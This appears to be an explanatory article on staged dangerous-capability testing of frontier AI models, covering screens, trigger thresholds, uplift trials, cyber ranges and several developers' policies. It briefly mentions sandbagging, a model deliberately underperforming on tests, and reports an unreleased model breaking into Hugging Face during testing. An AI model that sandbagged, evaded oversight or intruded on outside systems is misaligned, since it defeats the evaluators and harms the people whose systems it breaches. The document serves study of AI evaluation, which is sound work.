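# Staged evaluation of AI models: running harder tests only when simpler ones show warning signs

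## What is a staged evaluation battery?

A staged evaluation battery, or staged battery for short, is a set of tests for dangerous abilities in an AI model, in which the result of each stage decides whether testers run the next. Cheap, mostly automated tests come first, and slower tests that need human experts or volunteers follow only if the earlier ones turn up a warning sign. AI companies and government institutes use staged batteries on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, lists the main concerns: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour, such as doing AI research without people.

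Suppose a company has finished training a new model. Its safety team first gives the model 300 automatically marked questions about troubleshooting virology lab work. The team decided beforehand that a score of 40% would call for a closer look, and the model scores 46%. So the company brings in a handful of virologists, who spend two weeks posing as malicious users and pressing the model for help (testers call this expert red teaming). The virologists come away worried, so the company runs an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. It recruits volunteers with no laboratory training, gives half of them the model and the other half only an internet search engine, and has everyone attempt the same harmless laboratory tasks.

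The company and its numbers are imaginary, but tests like these exist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an automated test of 322 virology questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote to probe the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work. It also describes a March 2026 uplift study, in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley asked novices biosecurity questions and gave them access to several frontier models. These novices answered about four times as accurately as others who had only internet search.

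### What the tests are looking for

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a *dangerous capability* as a skill that materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. An impressive skill can therefore be harmless. Reciting a virology textbook probably weakens no constraint, since the textbook is in the library, but telling a beginner why an experiment keeps failing might weaken one, if practical experience is what most beginners lack.

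How much of such an ability is too much? Developers answer with a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which they have said that stronger safeguards are needed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's long statement of its safety strategy, put it at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to the tools that already exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a concrete example. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 offered. Such a model may not go out to the public until OpenAI has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the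 risk. (The wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI has since announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the framework will change.)

A capability threshold describes what could happen in the world, which no test can measure directly. Thresholds are often vague, and Shah and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and which weapons are in scope before anyone can design a test. The decisive experiment, asking amateurs to build a pathogen and counting how many succeed, would also be a crime. Testers therefore use a *proxy task*, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. The 300 questions are a proxy, and so are the harmless laboratory tasks in the uplift trial, though these are much closer to the dangerous task.

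Proxy tasks are better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls for tasks that appear to be prerequisites for the capability, so that a model that cannot do the task very likely lacks the capability too. A model that can do the task may or may not have the capability. This reasoning holds only if the task really is a prerequisite. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of whether a model can come up with ideas for new biological threats. A model might fail that test and still help an attacker in a way nobody tested.

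How far a low score can be trusted also depends on how hard the testers tried to get a high one. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test, through better prompts, tools or extra training. Shah and colleagues propose that testers put in roughly as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. They cite work from 2024 that raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, with changes such as letting the model use tools and reason step by step. OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses a request, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software it has. It still regards the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. In the imagined case, a careless team might have got only 30% from the model that scored 46%.

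### The gate

The question set in the imagined case is a *screen*, a cheap early test that determines whether harder testing follows. The virologists' two weeks and the uplift trial are *follow-up tests*, harder and more expensive tests that the company runs only if a screen flags the model. The *gate* is the rule for which screen results lead to follow-up tests. Here, the company brings in the virologists if the model scores 40% or more, so 40% is the *trigger threshold*. A battery can have more than one gate. In this case, the company decided whether to run the uplift trial after the virologists reported back, and it probably would not have recruited the volunteers if the virologists had been unimpressed.

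The trigger threshold is a score on a particular test, which the testers can change whenever they like, whereas the capability threshold is a level of real ability to do harm. Developers generally want a model to reach the trigger threshold while it is still some way short of the capability threshold. The margin between the two is the *safety buffer*.

Real policies follow this pattern under other names. OpenAI calls its screens "scalable evaluations", its trigger thresholds "indicative thresholds" and its follow-up tests "deep dives", which include expert red teaming and laboratory studies by outside groups. Under METR's template, a developer can keep using only low-cost benchmarks as long as its models score below set levels of general ability, score well below human experts and leading models on questions about the dangerous subjects, and have had no special training on chemical or biological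 data. If any of these conditions fails, more intensive evaluations begin.

Two other practices resemble a staged battery. One is running all the same tests on every model at once, which involves no gate. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that real assessments may well run different kinds of test in parallel. The other is the cascade used in automated software search, such as the one in *EvoViM* (2026), where a candidate program must pass lightweight code checks before it gets a fuller run. The search gives extra testing to the candidates that look best, in order to keep them, while a staged battery gives it to the models that look most dangerous, in order to find out whether they are.

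### Why developers stage their tests

The tests that are quickest to run reveal the least about real danger. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its automated benchmarks as asking a model hundreds of questions to quickly gauge what it can do. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published under the institute's earlier name, called such assessments "broad but shallow" and said they were used to guide its human experts. Anyone can repeat an automated test cheaply on the next model. But somebody planning an attack would ask a question, fail, and try again with a new one, and as Zhang notes, automated tests capture little of that back-and-forth.

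Red teaming captures more of it, because a person who knows the subject can follow up on a half-useful answer. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as the model produces something harmful, and that their reports rarely compare the results with what a determined person could have managed using ordinary web search. The virologists can therefore show that the model gives alarming answers without showing that those answers would make much difference to anybody. An uplift trial measures that difference directly, because it has a control group.

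Even then, the results can depend heavily on how closely the trial resembles the real activity. CSIS compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and AI help had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Still, the written protocols alone would have given a much more alarming picture than the laboratory trial did.

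Developers don't run the best test every time, mostly because it would take too much time and too many people. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons based on automated benchmarks take days. Targeted tests of particular skills, which mix automated and manual work, take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings need further investigation. The Forum says that full simulations with human participants are extremely resource-intensive and may not be feasible, or even informative, for every model. Developers also release models more often than they used to. OpenAI says this is why it relies on automated tests that can keep up, which it checks with periodic in-depth evaluations.

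Under those conditions, staging is an attractive compromise because most of the effort goes to the few models that seem to need it, and a small update to an old model does not take up the time of a dozen virologists. If a low score on the screen reliably meant that a model lacked the capability, the company would lose almost nothing by skipping the harder tests.

### Misses and false alarms

A screen raises a *false alarm* when it flags a model that lacks the capability. The virologists in the imagined case might have spent their two weeks and found that the model could answer textbook questions but not solve practical problems. The company would have lost money and perhaps delayed its release, but it would know that the model lacked the capability. A *miss* occurs when the screen fails to flag a model that has the capability. Suppose the same model had scored 36% because the team wrote poor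 prompts. The virologists would never have tested it, and the company would have released it believing that its testing had gone well.

When a screen wrongly flags a safe model, the next test can correct the error, but when it misses a dangerous one, testing stops. The whole battery therefore misses at least every dangerous model that the first screen misses, however good its uplift trial is. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment, since overlooking a harmful capability has worse consequences than testing more than necessary. METR's template likewise sets its scores conservatively, because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for the risky abilities.

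Testing ends by default when a model stays below the indicative thresholds. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may then recommend no further action, but it can also ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence. This discretion is useful, but it depends on someone having a reason to suspect a model whose scores look fine.

The asymmetry doesn't mean that false alarms can be ignored. A screen that flagged every model would never miss a dangerous one, but it would be useless because the company would have to run every test on every model. Two measures cover both kinds of error. *Sensitivity* is the share of models with the capability that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of models without it that the test doesn't flag. Suppose five of twenty models have the dangerous capability. If a screen flags four of those five, its sensitivity is 80%. If it also flags three of the fifteen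 harmless models, its specificity is 80% too, because it leaves the other twelve unflagged. Lowering the trigger threshold would tend to catch the fifth dangerous model but also cause more false alarms. OpenAI says that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, which is four out of seven in this example.

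Some screening happens before a model answers any questions. Developers and institutes often choose which models to test by how much computing power was used to train them, since more computing power usually means more ability. UK AISI has described this approach and admitted that it could miss other systems that pose a risk. An obvious example would be a smaller model that is unusually capable in biology.

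Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Yet skipping the harder tests after a low score relies on the screen to show safety. If Krueger is right, a low score is only a reason to expect less danger, and the strength of that reason depends on the screen's sensitivity.

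A staged battery is worst at measuring its screen's sensitivity. Every flagged model goes on to a harder test, which reveals any false alarms. To count the misses, a developer would also have to run the harder tests on models that the screen cleared, which staging is meant to avoid.

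## What are the stages, from quick benchmarks to simulated attacks?

The Frontier Model Forum sorts its member companies' tests into three types. A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with older models the company has already tested. A *bottleneck assessment* checks for particular skills that most attackers lack. A *threat simulation assessment* simulates a large part of an attack, with safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. A low result in any of them can end the testing, but the type of test affects how strong that evidence is, the argument for stopping, and how that argument can be wrong.

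### Choosing which models to test

Developers that train many models sort them before these assessments begin. Some exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, except specialised ones, such as those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Research and testing staff also review the plans for each model, because a flagship release, a new architecture or a new type of input makes a jump in ability more likely. Companies usually skip the assessments for a model they expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Forum regards this early sorting as sufficient evidence of lower risk.

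The level that counts as "well below the frontier" rises as the leading models improve. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, with the leading private models. On the institute's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best private models of four months earlier. A four-month gap may not count as "well below". But a model that trails the leaders by a year could still match one that got a full assessment when it was new, and a company that looked only at the gap would skip the full assessment.

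Some companies also monitor models during training. They can track *perplexity*, which measures a model's errors in predicting the next piece of text. Testers can calculate it on scientific writing before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. If it improves suddenly and out of line with earlier generations, the company may investigate before training ends. If the investigation confirms the problem, the company may tighten security for the rest of training. Unexpectedly poor results can also prompt more tests, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose (*sandbagging*). The Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably say what a given benchmark gain will mean for real-world ability.

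### Comparing a model with its predecessors

A relative capability assessment consists mostly of automated benchmarks, which testers give to the new model and an older one under the same conditions. Typical choices are LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks from biology research, and SWE-bench, in which the model fixes bugs in real software. The assessment takes days. Testers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a worrying level. They need to leave a wide margin below that level because chance affects scores on a small sample. If testers draw 50 random questions from a set of 500, a model that would score 40% on the whole set can easily score six or seven percentage points higher or lower on the sample.

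The company can clear a model if it is less capable than an older one that the company judged safe without safeguards. It can also clear a model that is about as capable as an older one with safeguards, as long as the new model gets similar safeguards. In that case, the assessment doesn't show that the new model would be safe without them. Either way, any mistake the company made about the older model carries over to the new one.

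If the new model beats every older model available for comparison, the company has to decide how much the improvement matters. According to the Forum, this depends mainly on how close the model might be to a capability threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real ability. A small gain could be serious near the threshold, but a modest gain may need no further testing if the model is far below it, because even a large measurement error wouldn't bring the model close.

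Developers may also decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a set amount of improvement or time, even if the simpler tests show no warning signs. The Forum's reason is that benchmarks may miss a sudden jump in ability. Such a rule would also catch small improvements that add up. Five successive models might each be only slightly better than the last, but the fifth could be much more capable than any model the company has tested in depth.

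A model that can interpret photographs of an experiment may be more useful to a novice than a higher-scoring model that reads only text. The Forum says that a new ability of this sort could warrant a thorough assessment even if the model scores below frontier models on general benchmarks.

### Finding what stands in an attacker's way

Bottleneck assessments start from *threat modelling*, in which experts work out how an attack might unfold and what makes it hard. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several firms now do this for cyberattacks, which lets them design tests around the abilities that matter most. In biology, the experts might decide that the main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory experience, and testers would then check whether the model can make up for it.

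For the biology tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, UK AISI staff gave models pictures of problems a novice would meet at the lab bench, such as contamination or hard-to-identify colonies in a petri dish. They worded the questions as a novice would and compared the models' advice with that of experts.

The imagined company's 300 questions and its two weeks of red teaming would both count as bottleneck assessment, so a gate can fall within a single type of assessment. The Forum describes a typical sequence of automated tests, manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and sometimes another attempt to improve elicitation, which together can take a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold.

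A company can clear a model at this stage by showing that one bottleneck remains. If an attack requires planning, materials and laboratory skill, for example, a model that is superb at planning but no help in the laboratory still leaves a novice unable to carry it out. Testers therefore don't have to measure everything, but their conclusion depends entirely on that one missing skill. An attacker might get it from a second model, and the Forum warns that testing models one at a time can miss this. A new software tool might also supply it a few months after the test. Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin for better techniques or by treating each result as valid for a limited time.

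It is also hard to say how good a model must be before a bottleneck is gone. Developers may compare a novice using the model with a human expert, and if the novice performs well below the expert on the key tasks, they take that as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that the danger begins only near expert level, which may be false for attacks that a competent amateur could carry out.

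A model that gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify may go on to a threat simulation. The company may instead skip the simulation and put safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Acting out the attack

A threat simulation can be an uplift trial in which volunteers do harmless tasks that resemble the sequence of a real attack. For attacks that a model might carry out alone, testers don't need volunteers and can let the model act freely in an isolated computer environment.

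This stage tests the whole sequence, so a low result doesn't depend on anyone having identified the right bottleneck. If people with the model's help still fail, or do only a little better than people without it, the company can clear the model even if it did well on narrower tests. No harder stage follows a high result, which the company uses to estimate the risk and judge whether its planned safeguards would be adequate. For that estimate, analysts have to combine the measured uplift with guesses about how many people might attempt such an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. The Forum says there is no consensus on how to do this.

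A simulated attack can overstate the danger, because organisers give their volunteers a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. A small trial can also miss a real effect. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which found no significant effect, had 153 participants in total.

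Few companies could repeat a trial of that size for every release, so the Forum suggests running such studies periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, and applying the findings to representative models. The most expensive stage would then run on a schedule, regardless of any particular model's screening score.

The Forum presents this order as a conceptual framework, and real assessments don't always follow it. A company might run an uplift trial early to find out whether a supposed bottleneck really stops people. Testers can also use trial results to learn which bottleneck scores go along with real uplift, which helps them set trigger thresholds. Some developers put in safeguards that should be strong enough for any likely result, then continue the detailed tests alongside a limited release.

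### One model through METR's battery

METR's template for companies behind the frontier provides a complete staged battery of tests but leaves the trigger thresholds blank. It includes reference scores from human experts and leading models of 2024. The table below fills in invented thresholds and adds invented scores for an imaginary model.

| Area | Test | Reference score | Trigger threshold (invented) | Imaginary model |
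|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | GPT-4o: 85.7% | 80% | 77% |
| General ability | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4o: 39.0% | 25% | 18% |
| General ability | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4o: 76.6% | 65% | 61% |
| General ability | HumanEval (short programming problems) | GPT-4o: 91.0% | 80% | 78% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | LAB-Bench ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | Human expert: 79%; GPT-4o: 57.4% | 45% | **49%** |
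| Chemical and biological weapons | BioLP-Bench (laboratory procedures) | Average expert: 38.4%; GPT-4o: 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Cyberattack | eyeballvul (finding weaknesses in code) | Claude 3 Opus: 14.1% | 8% | 6% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 48.8% | 35% | 31% |

The first four tests make up what METR calls the General Capability Threshold, and the other four make up its Pre-Hazard Thresholds. The remaining condition, that the model has had no special training on chemical or biological data, isn't scored. The imaginary model meets it because it learned from ordinary text and code. The model also scores below the threshold on seven of the eight tests. But it scores 49% on ProtocolQA, above the 45% threshold, and exceeding one threshold is enough to trigger the next stage of testing.

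This rule is triggered much more easily than the one for bottlenecks, which moves a model on only if it gets past all of them. If each of the eight tests had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors were independent, about 34% of harmless models would be flagged by at least one test. In practice the errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower.

The ProtocolQA result also depends on how the company ran the test. METR's reference score for GPT-4o comes from asking the model each question 32 times and keeping the most common answer. A company that asked each question only once would probably get a lower score from its own model, perhaps too low to trigger the harder tests.

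Once warning signs trigger the harder tests, staff must inform the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company. The template lets the company skip hazards if it already has strong reason to think the model is harmless in those areas, so here it would probably concentrate on biology. One of METR's suggested tests is an uplift trial with people who have a technical background but no relevant expertise. Elicitation has to match what someone who stole the model might try, which can include fine-tuning it for harmful tasks.

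Once a benchmark raises an alarm, the company can no longer assume the model is safe and bears the burden of proof. It has to write a report on what the model cannot do, and an internal committee and an outside organisation decide which dangerous capabilities the evidence rules out. If they can't rule one out, the company must add the required safeguards or stop development and release until it has done so. It also has four weeks from the start of the evaluations to confirm that its protection against theft is good enough for a model of this ability, and must halt further frontier development if it misses that deadline.

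If the volunteers do no better with the model than without it and the reviewers are satisfied, the company can release the model. After that, the timing of the intensive evaluations depends on compute and elapsed time instead of benchmark scores. The template requires a new round for any model with at least four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for improvements in method) of the last model that went through them. It also requires a round at least every six months, because better prompts and tools can make an old model more capable. A successor with only twice the compute could therefore wait for the next six-monthly round, even if it scored higher on ProtocolQA.

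### Difficulty ladders

Testers can also arrange tasks within a single subject from easy to hard, in a *difficulty ladder*. UK AISI has one with 96 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained practice system. Many of the tasks are *capture-the-flag* challenges, which a model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text, so a computer can mark them.

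The difficulty levels correspond to how much experience a person would need to do the tasks. UK AISI uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst, and 25 suit an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field. Another 19 call for three to ten years of experience, and eight call for more than ten.

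Testing models on tasks of increasing difficulty lets testers notice a capability while it is still developing. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, so a test made up only of those tasks would have produced only zeros until then. On apprentice-level tasks, the best models had been improving since late 2023, when they succeeded less than 9% of the time. A developer could set its trigger threshold at one of the easier levels and keep the harder ones as a safety buffer.

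Years of experience are a rough measure, so the institute also estimates how long each task would take an expert. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. From these times and a model's success rates, it calculates a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of success at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, though, because AI models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

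The ladder of tasks has also become too short. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. By spring 2026 the best models succeeded at those six nearly every time. This is known as *saturation*, when a test can no longer be used to distinguish between models. UK AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text). It acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. The limit is reasonable for keeping a trend line consistent, but a screen for danger that used it could miss dangerous capabilities, since a determined attacker would pay for more tokens.

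Reducing results from several levels of difficulty to a single score can hide what matters most. METR's separate protocol for testing how well models act on their own has seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Tasks at level *n* take a person between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes, so they range from a few minutes to more than a month of working time. Testers average a model's success rate at each level, add the seven averages to get *L*, and convert *L* to a horizon in hours, *H* = 4ᴸ/60.

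One of METR's illustrative models does well on tasks up to a day long but completes none that are longer, which gives it a horizon of 8.2 hours. Another is less reliable on short tasks but completes 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones, and its horizon is only 2.8 hours. A five-hour threshold would flag the first model and clear the second, even though an attacker with time to retry would probably prefer the second. METR does ask testers to check whether success rates fall roughly as expected as tasks get harder.

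METR designed this ladder for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. It hopes that cheaper approximations will let developers save the full version for the highest-stakes decisions. Developers would then screen models with an approximation and use the full ladder as the follow-up test.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Even the hardest capture-the-flag challenge tests skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI has therefore built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

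The score is the number of steps a model completes, usually averaged over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. Models that never finish still get a score, so the range can be used to compare different levels of ability. But when a model stalls, evaluators can't tell from the score whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

Because the steps come in order, an early failure also leaves the later ones untested. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT section, so UK AISI could conclude little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. UK AISI has split another range into nine flags, each with its own difficulty level, and gives separate results for the first three.

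The ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Success therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly protected networks, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one. Failure on such easy targets is more informative, provided the model had enough tokens. UK AISI expects scores to keep rising beyond the current limit of 100 million tokens. Several models have now completed The Last Ones, including Kimi K3, which American and British evaluators tested jointly, as TechInformed reported. UK AISI plans harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

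Once a range exists, running it is cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so ten runs cost about $850. The range also doesn't use many more tokens than the short tasks. Five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, at up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use 875 million tokens, compared with a billion for ten runs of the range. Every simulation in biology needs volunteers and laboratory space, but a cybersecurity tester who already has a range could run it on every new model.

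## Who gates tests this way, and what opens the gate?

AI companies mostly write their own rules for when a model gets the harder tests, and large developers have published theirs in safety policies since 2023. OpenAI leaves the decision to an internal committee and the chief executive. Anthropic used a formula in the 2024 version of its policy. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a score on a public benchmark. In the European Union and California, the law also filters models by how much computation went into training them.

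### Which models get screened

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that it judges to have a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, and any AI agent that goes well beyond the existing frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. The framework can apply again to an old model if its circumstances change, for example if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone could then run and modify). Minor updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate a larger one) are covered only if they are unexpectedly more capable.

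The rule for minor updates is a little circular, because nobody can know that an update is unexpectedly capable without testing it or watching people use it. Developers run ordinary benchmarks on nearly everything they train, so they would probably notice a large general jump in capability but might miss one confined to a single dangerous subject.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a more mechanical rule that called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Version 2, from April 2025, has no such numerical threshold. The older rule was easier to audit, because anyone with access to the training records could check whether the company had followed it, while a "plausible chance" would be hard to prove. But OpenAI notes in version 2 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.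 A rule tied to training compute would trigger evaluations of those capabilities late.

Judgements of this kind can go wrong before any test begins. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring is a safeguard, not a capability test, but a screening rule that exempts models nobody expects to be dangerous can fail in the same way. OpenAI now requires a new form of monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as one called Sol, but someone still has to judge whether a model is that capable before its training is over.

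Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, treats new models and updates differently. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs a full "critical capability assessment", whatever simpler tests show. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if internal reviewers accept the risk. The gate applies to later versions of the model. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a version greatly improved by further training can still count as an update and go through the screen first.

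Anthropic's 2024 policy put new models, and existing ones when needed, through a preliminary assessment that took few resources. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft screens its most capable models during the initial training run, when that run ends and before release. It then repeats the screen at least every six months, in case new tools or fine-tuning have made a model more capable.

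Whether a model gets screened also depends on the danger. Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its title with Microsoft's policy but covers OpenAI's legal duties, argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. A model unusually good at manipulation could therefore trigger harder tests at Google but not under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

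### What opens the gate

At OpenAI, staff set an indicative threshold for each automated test before they run it. They then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the scores and anything that might affect their interpretation, such as doubts about a test's method. The group can respond to a worrying remark in the report as well as to the scores. It also has reason to be careful with high scores, since OpenAI accepts that they don't establish that a model has reached a capability threshold.

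Google first checks how much an updated model has changed. After a round of *post-training* (the training that follows the initial run and shapes a model for use), staff carry out a "material capability change assessment". They consider the model's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light-weight versions of Google's "early warning evaluations", including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the capability thresholds. The update needs a new full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or is materially better, and if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

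Suppose Google cleared a model because it was no help with laboratory problems. That reason would still hold after an update that made the model much better at writing poetry. If an update let it work out why a cell culture keeps dying, the reason would no longer hold and the model would need the full assessment. This works well if the company recorded its original reasons precisely. If it recorded only that experts judged the model to be low risk, it is hard to tell which improvements would matter.

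The full assessment uses early warning evaluations built around specific threats, and testers give the model suitable tools and extra computation. Google compares the findings with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the capability threshold to flag a model if its line of models might reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. The right margin therefore depends on how quickly models are improving. The alert threshold can combine test results with expert opinion and other information rather than rely on a score alone. This may give a better picture of the model, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

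Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the capability threshold and prepares a "response plan". Most plans consist of safeguards. If the model is far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to change the alert threshold. That is sensible after a false alarm, since every later model would otherwise set off the same alarm. But it also lets Google, which would have to pay for more testing, change the threshold that triggers it. Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed".

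In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Its existing thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, concern severe harm. One of the new levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to find out about its own deployment and get around basic oversight. Google uses early warning evaluations for both kinds of level, but it defines alert thresholds only for the critical ones. A model that reaches the stealth level gets periodic reviews of the risk that it might act against its developers' intentions, including when only Google's staff use it. Most gates lead instead to a single round of harder tests.

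When Google assesses a model's AI research ability, it may also look beyond tests to how much its models have already sped up its own work. Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own researchers to speed up AI research, whereas attackers might try harder than its testers to get dangerous help with weapons or hacking. This argument is reasonable for models that Google uses heavily but weaker for a new one, because researchers need time to learn what it can do.

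Anthropic has changed its gate twice. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for tests for "warning signs" of the next AI Safety Level, a level of dangerous ability with a matching set of safeguards. The policy required these tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic built a safety buffer into the tests.

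The 2024 version added a preliminary assessment that took less work and checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in the risky subjects corresponded to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. If a model met neither condition, Anthropic did not have to test it further, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order more testing.

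Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had tested comprehensively, so small increases in effective compute accumulated. If each model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the successors would have 1.5, 2.25, about 3.4 and about 5.1 times the effective compute of the last comprehensively tested model. The fourth would exceed the factor of four and get the full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model with its immediate predecessor, improvement at this pace would never have reached the threshold, and only the six-month rule would have triggered a full assessment. METR's template for companies behind the frontier uses the same factor of four and the same six months.

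Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3, which relies heavily on Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers several models at once, including unreleased ones. Its misalignment argument consists of eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic has kept capability thresholds, and the report lists updated ones for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. But a report of this kind makes claims about a group of models over a period. That suits risks that build up across a company's systems, though it makes it less clear what result would trigger harder tests for a particular model.

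Microsoft screens for general ability. Its "leading indicator assessment" uses benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, long documents, planning and software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors of dangerous ones. A model that performs at the frontier then gets a "deeper capability assessment" of weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The first stage takes few resources, and testers don't need to handle any dangerous material. However, it could miss a specialised model that does poorly on general benchmarks but is excellent at designing proteins.

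Magic's gate is simpler still. Its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024) set a trigger threshold of 50% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, close to METR's reference score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time. Magic also set private thresholds on internal benchmarks. If a model crossed any of these thresholds, Magic would have to develop a full set of dangerous capability evaluations and planned safeguards before doing much further development or releasing the model.

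Magic's gate triggers tests that the company hasn't written yet. For a small company with weak models, that is probably a good use of money, because biology tests would be wasted on a model that can barely write code. But staff would then be designing the tests just when they had a competitive product ready to sell. Coding ability is also an odd screen for biological danger, though models that are better at coding have tended to be better at most other things too.

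### Must the harder tests follow?

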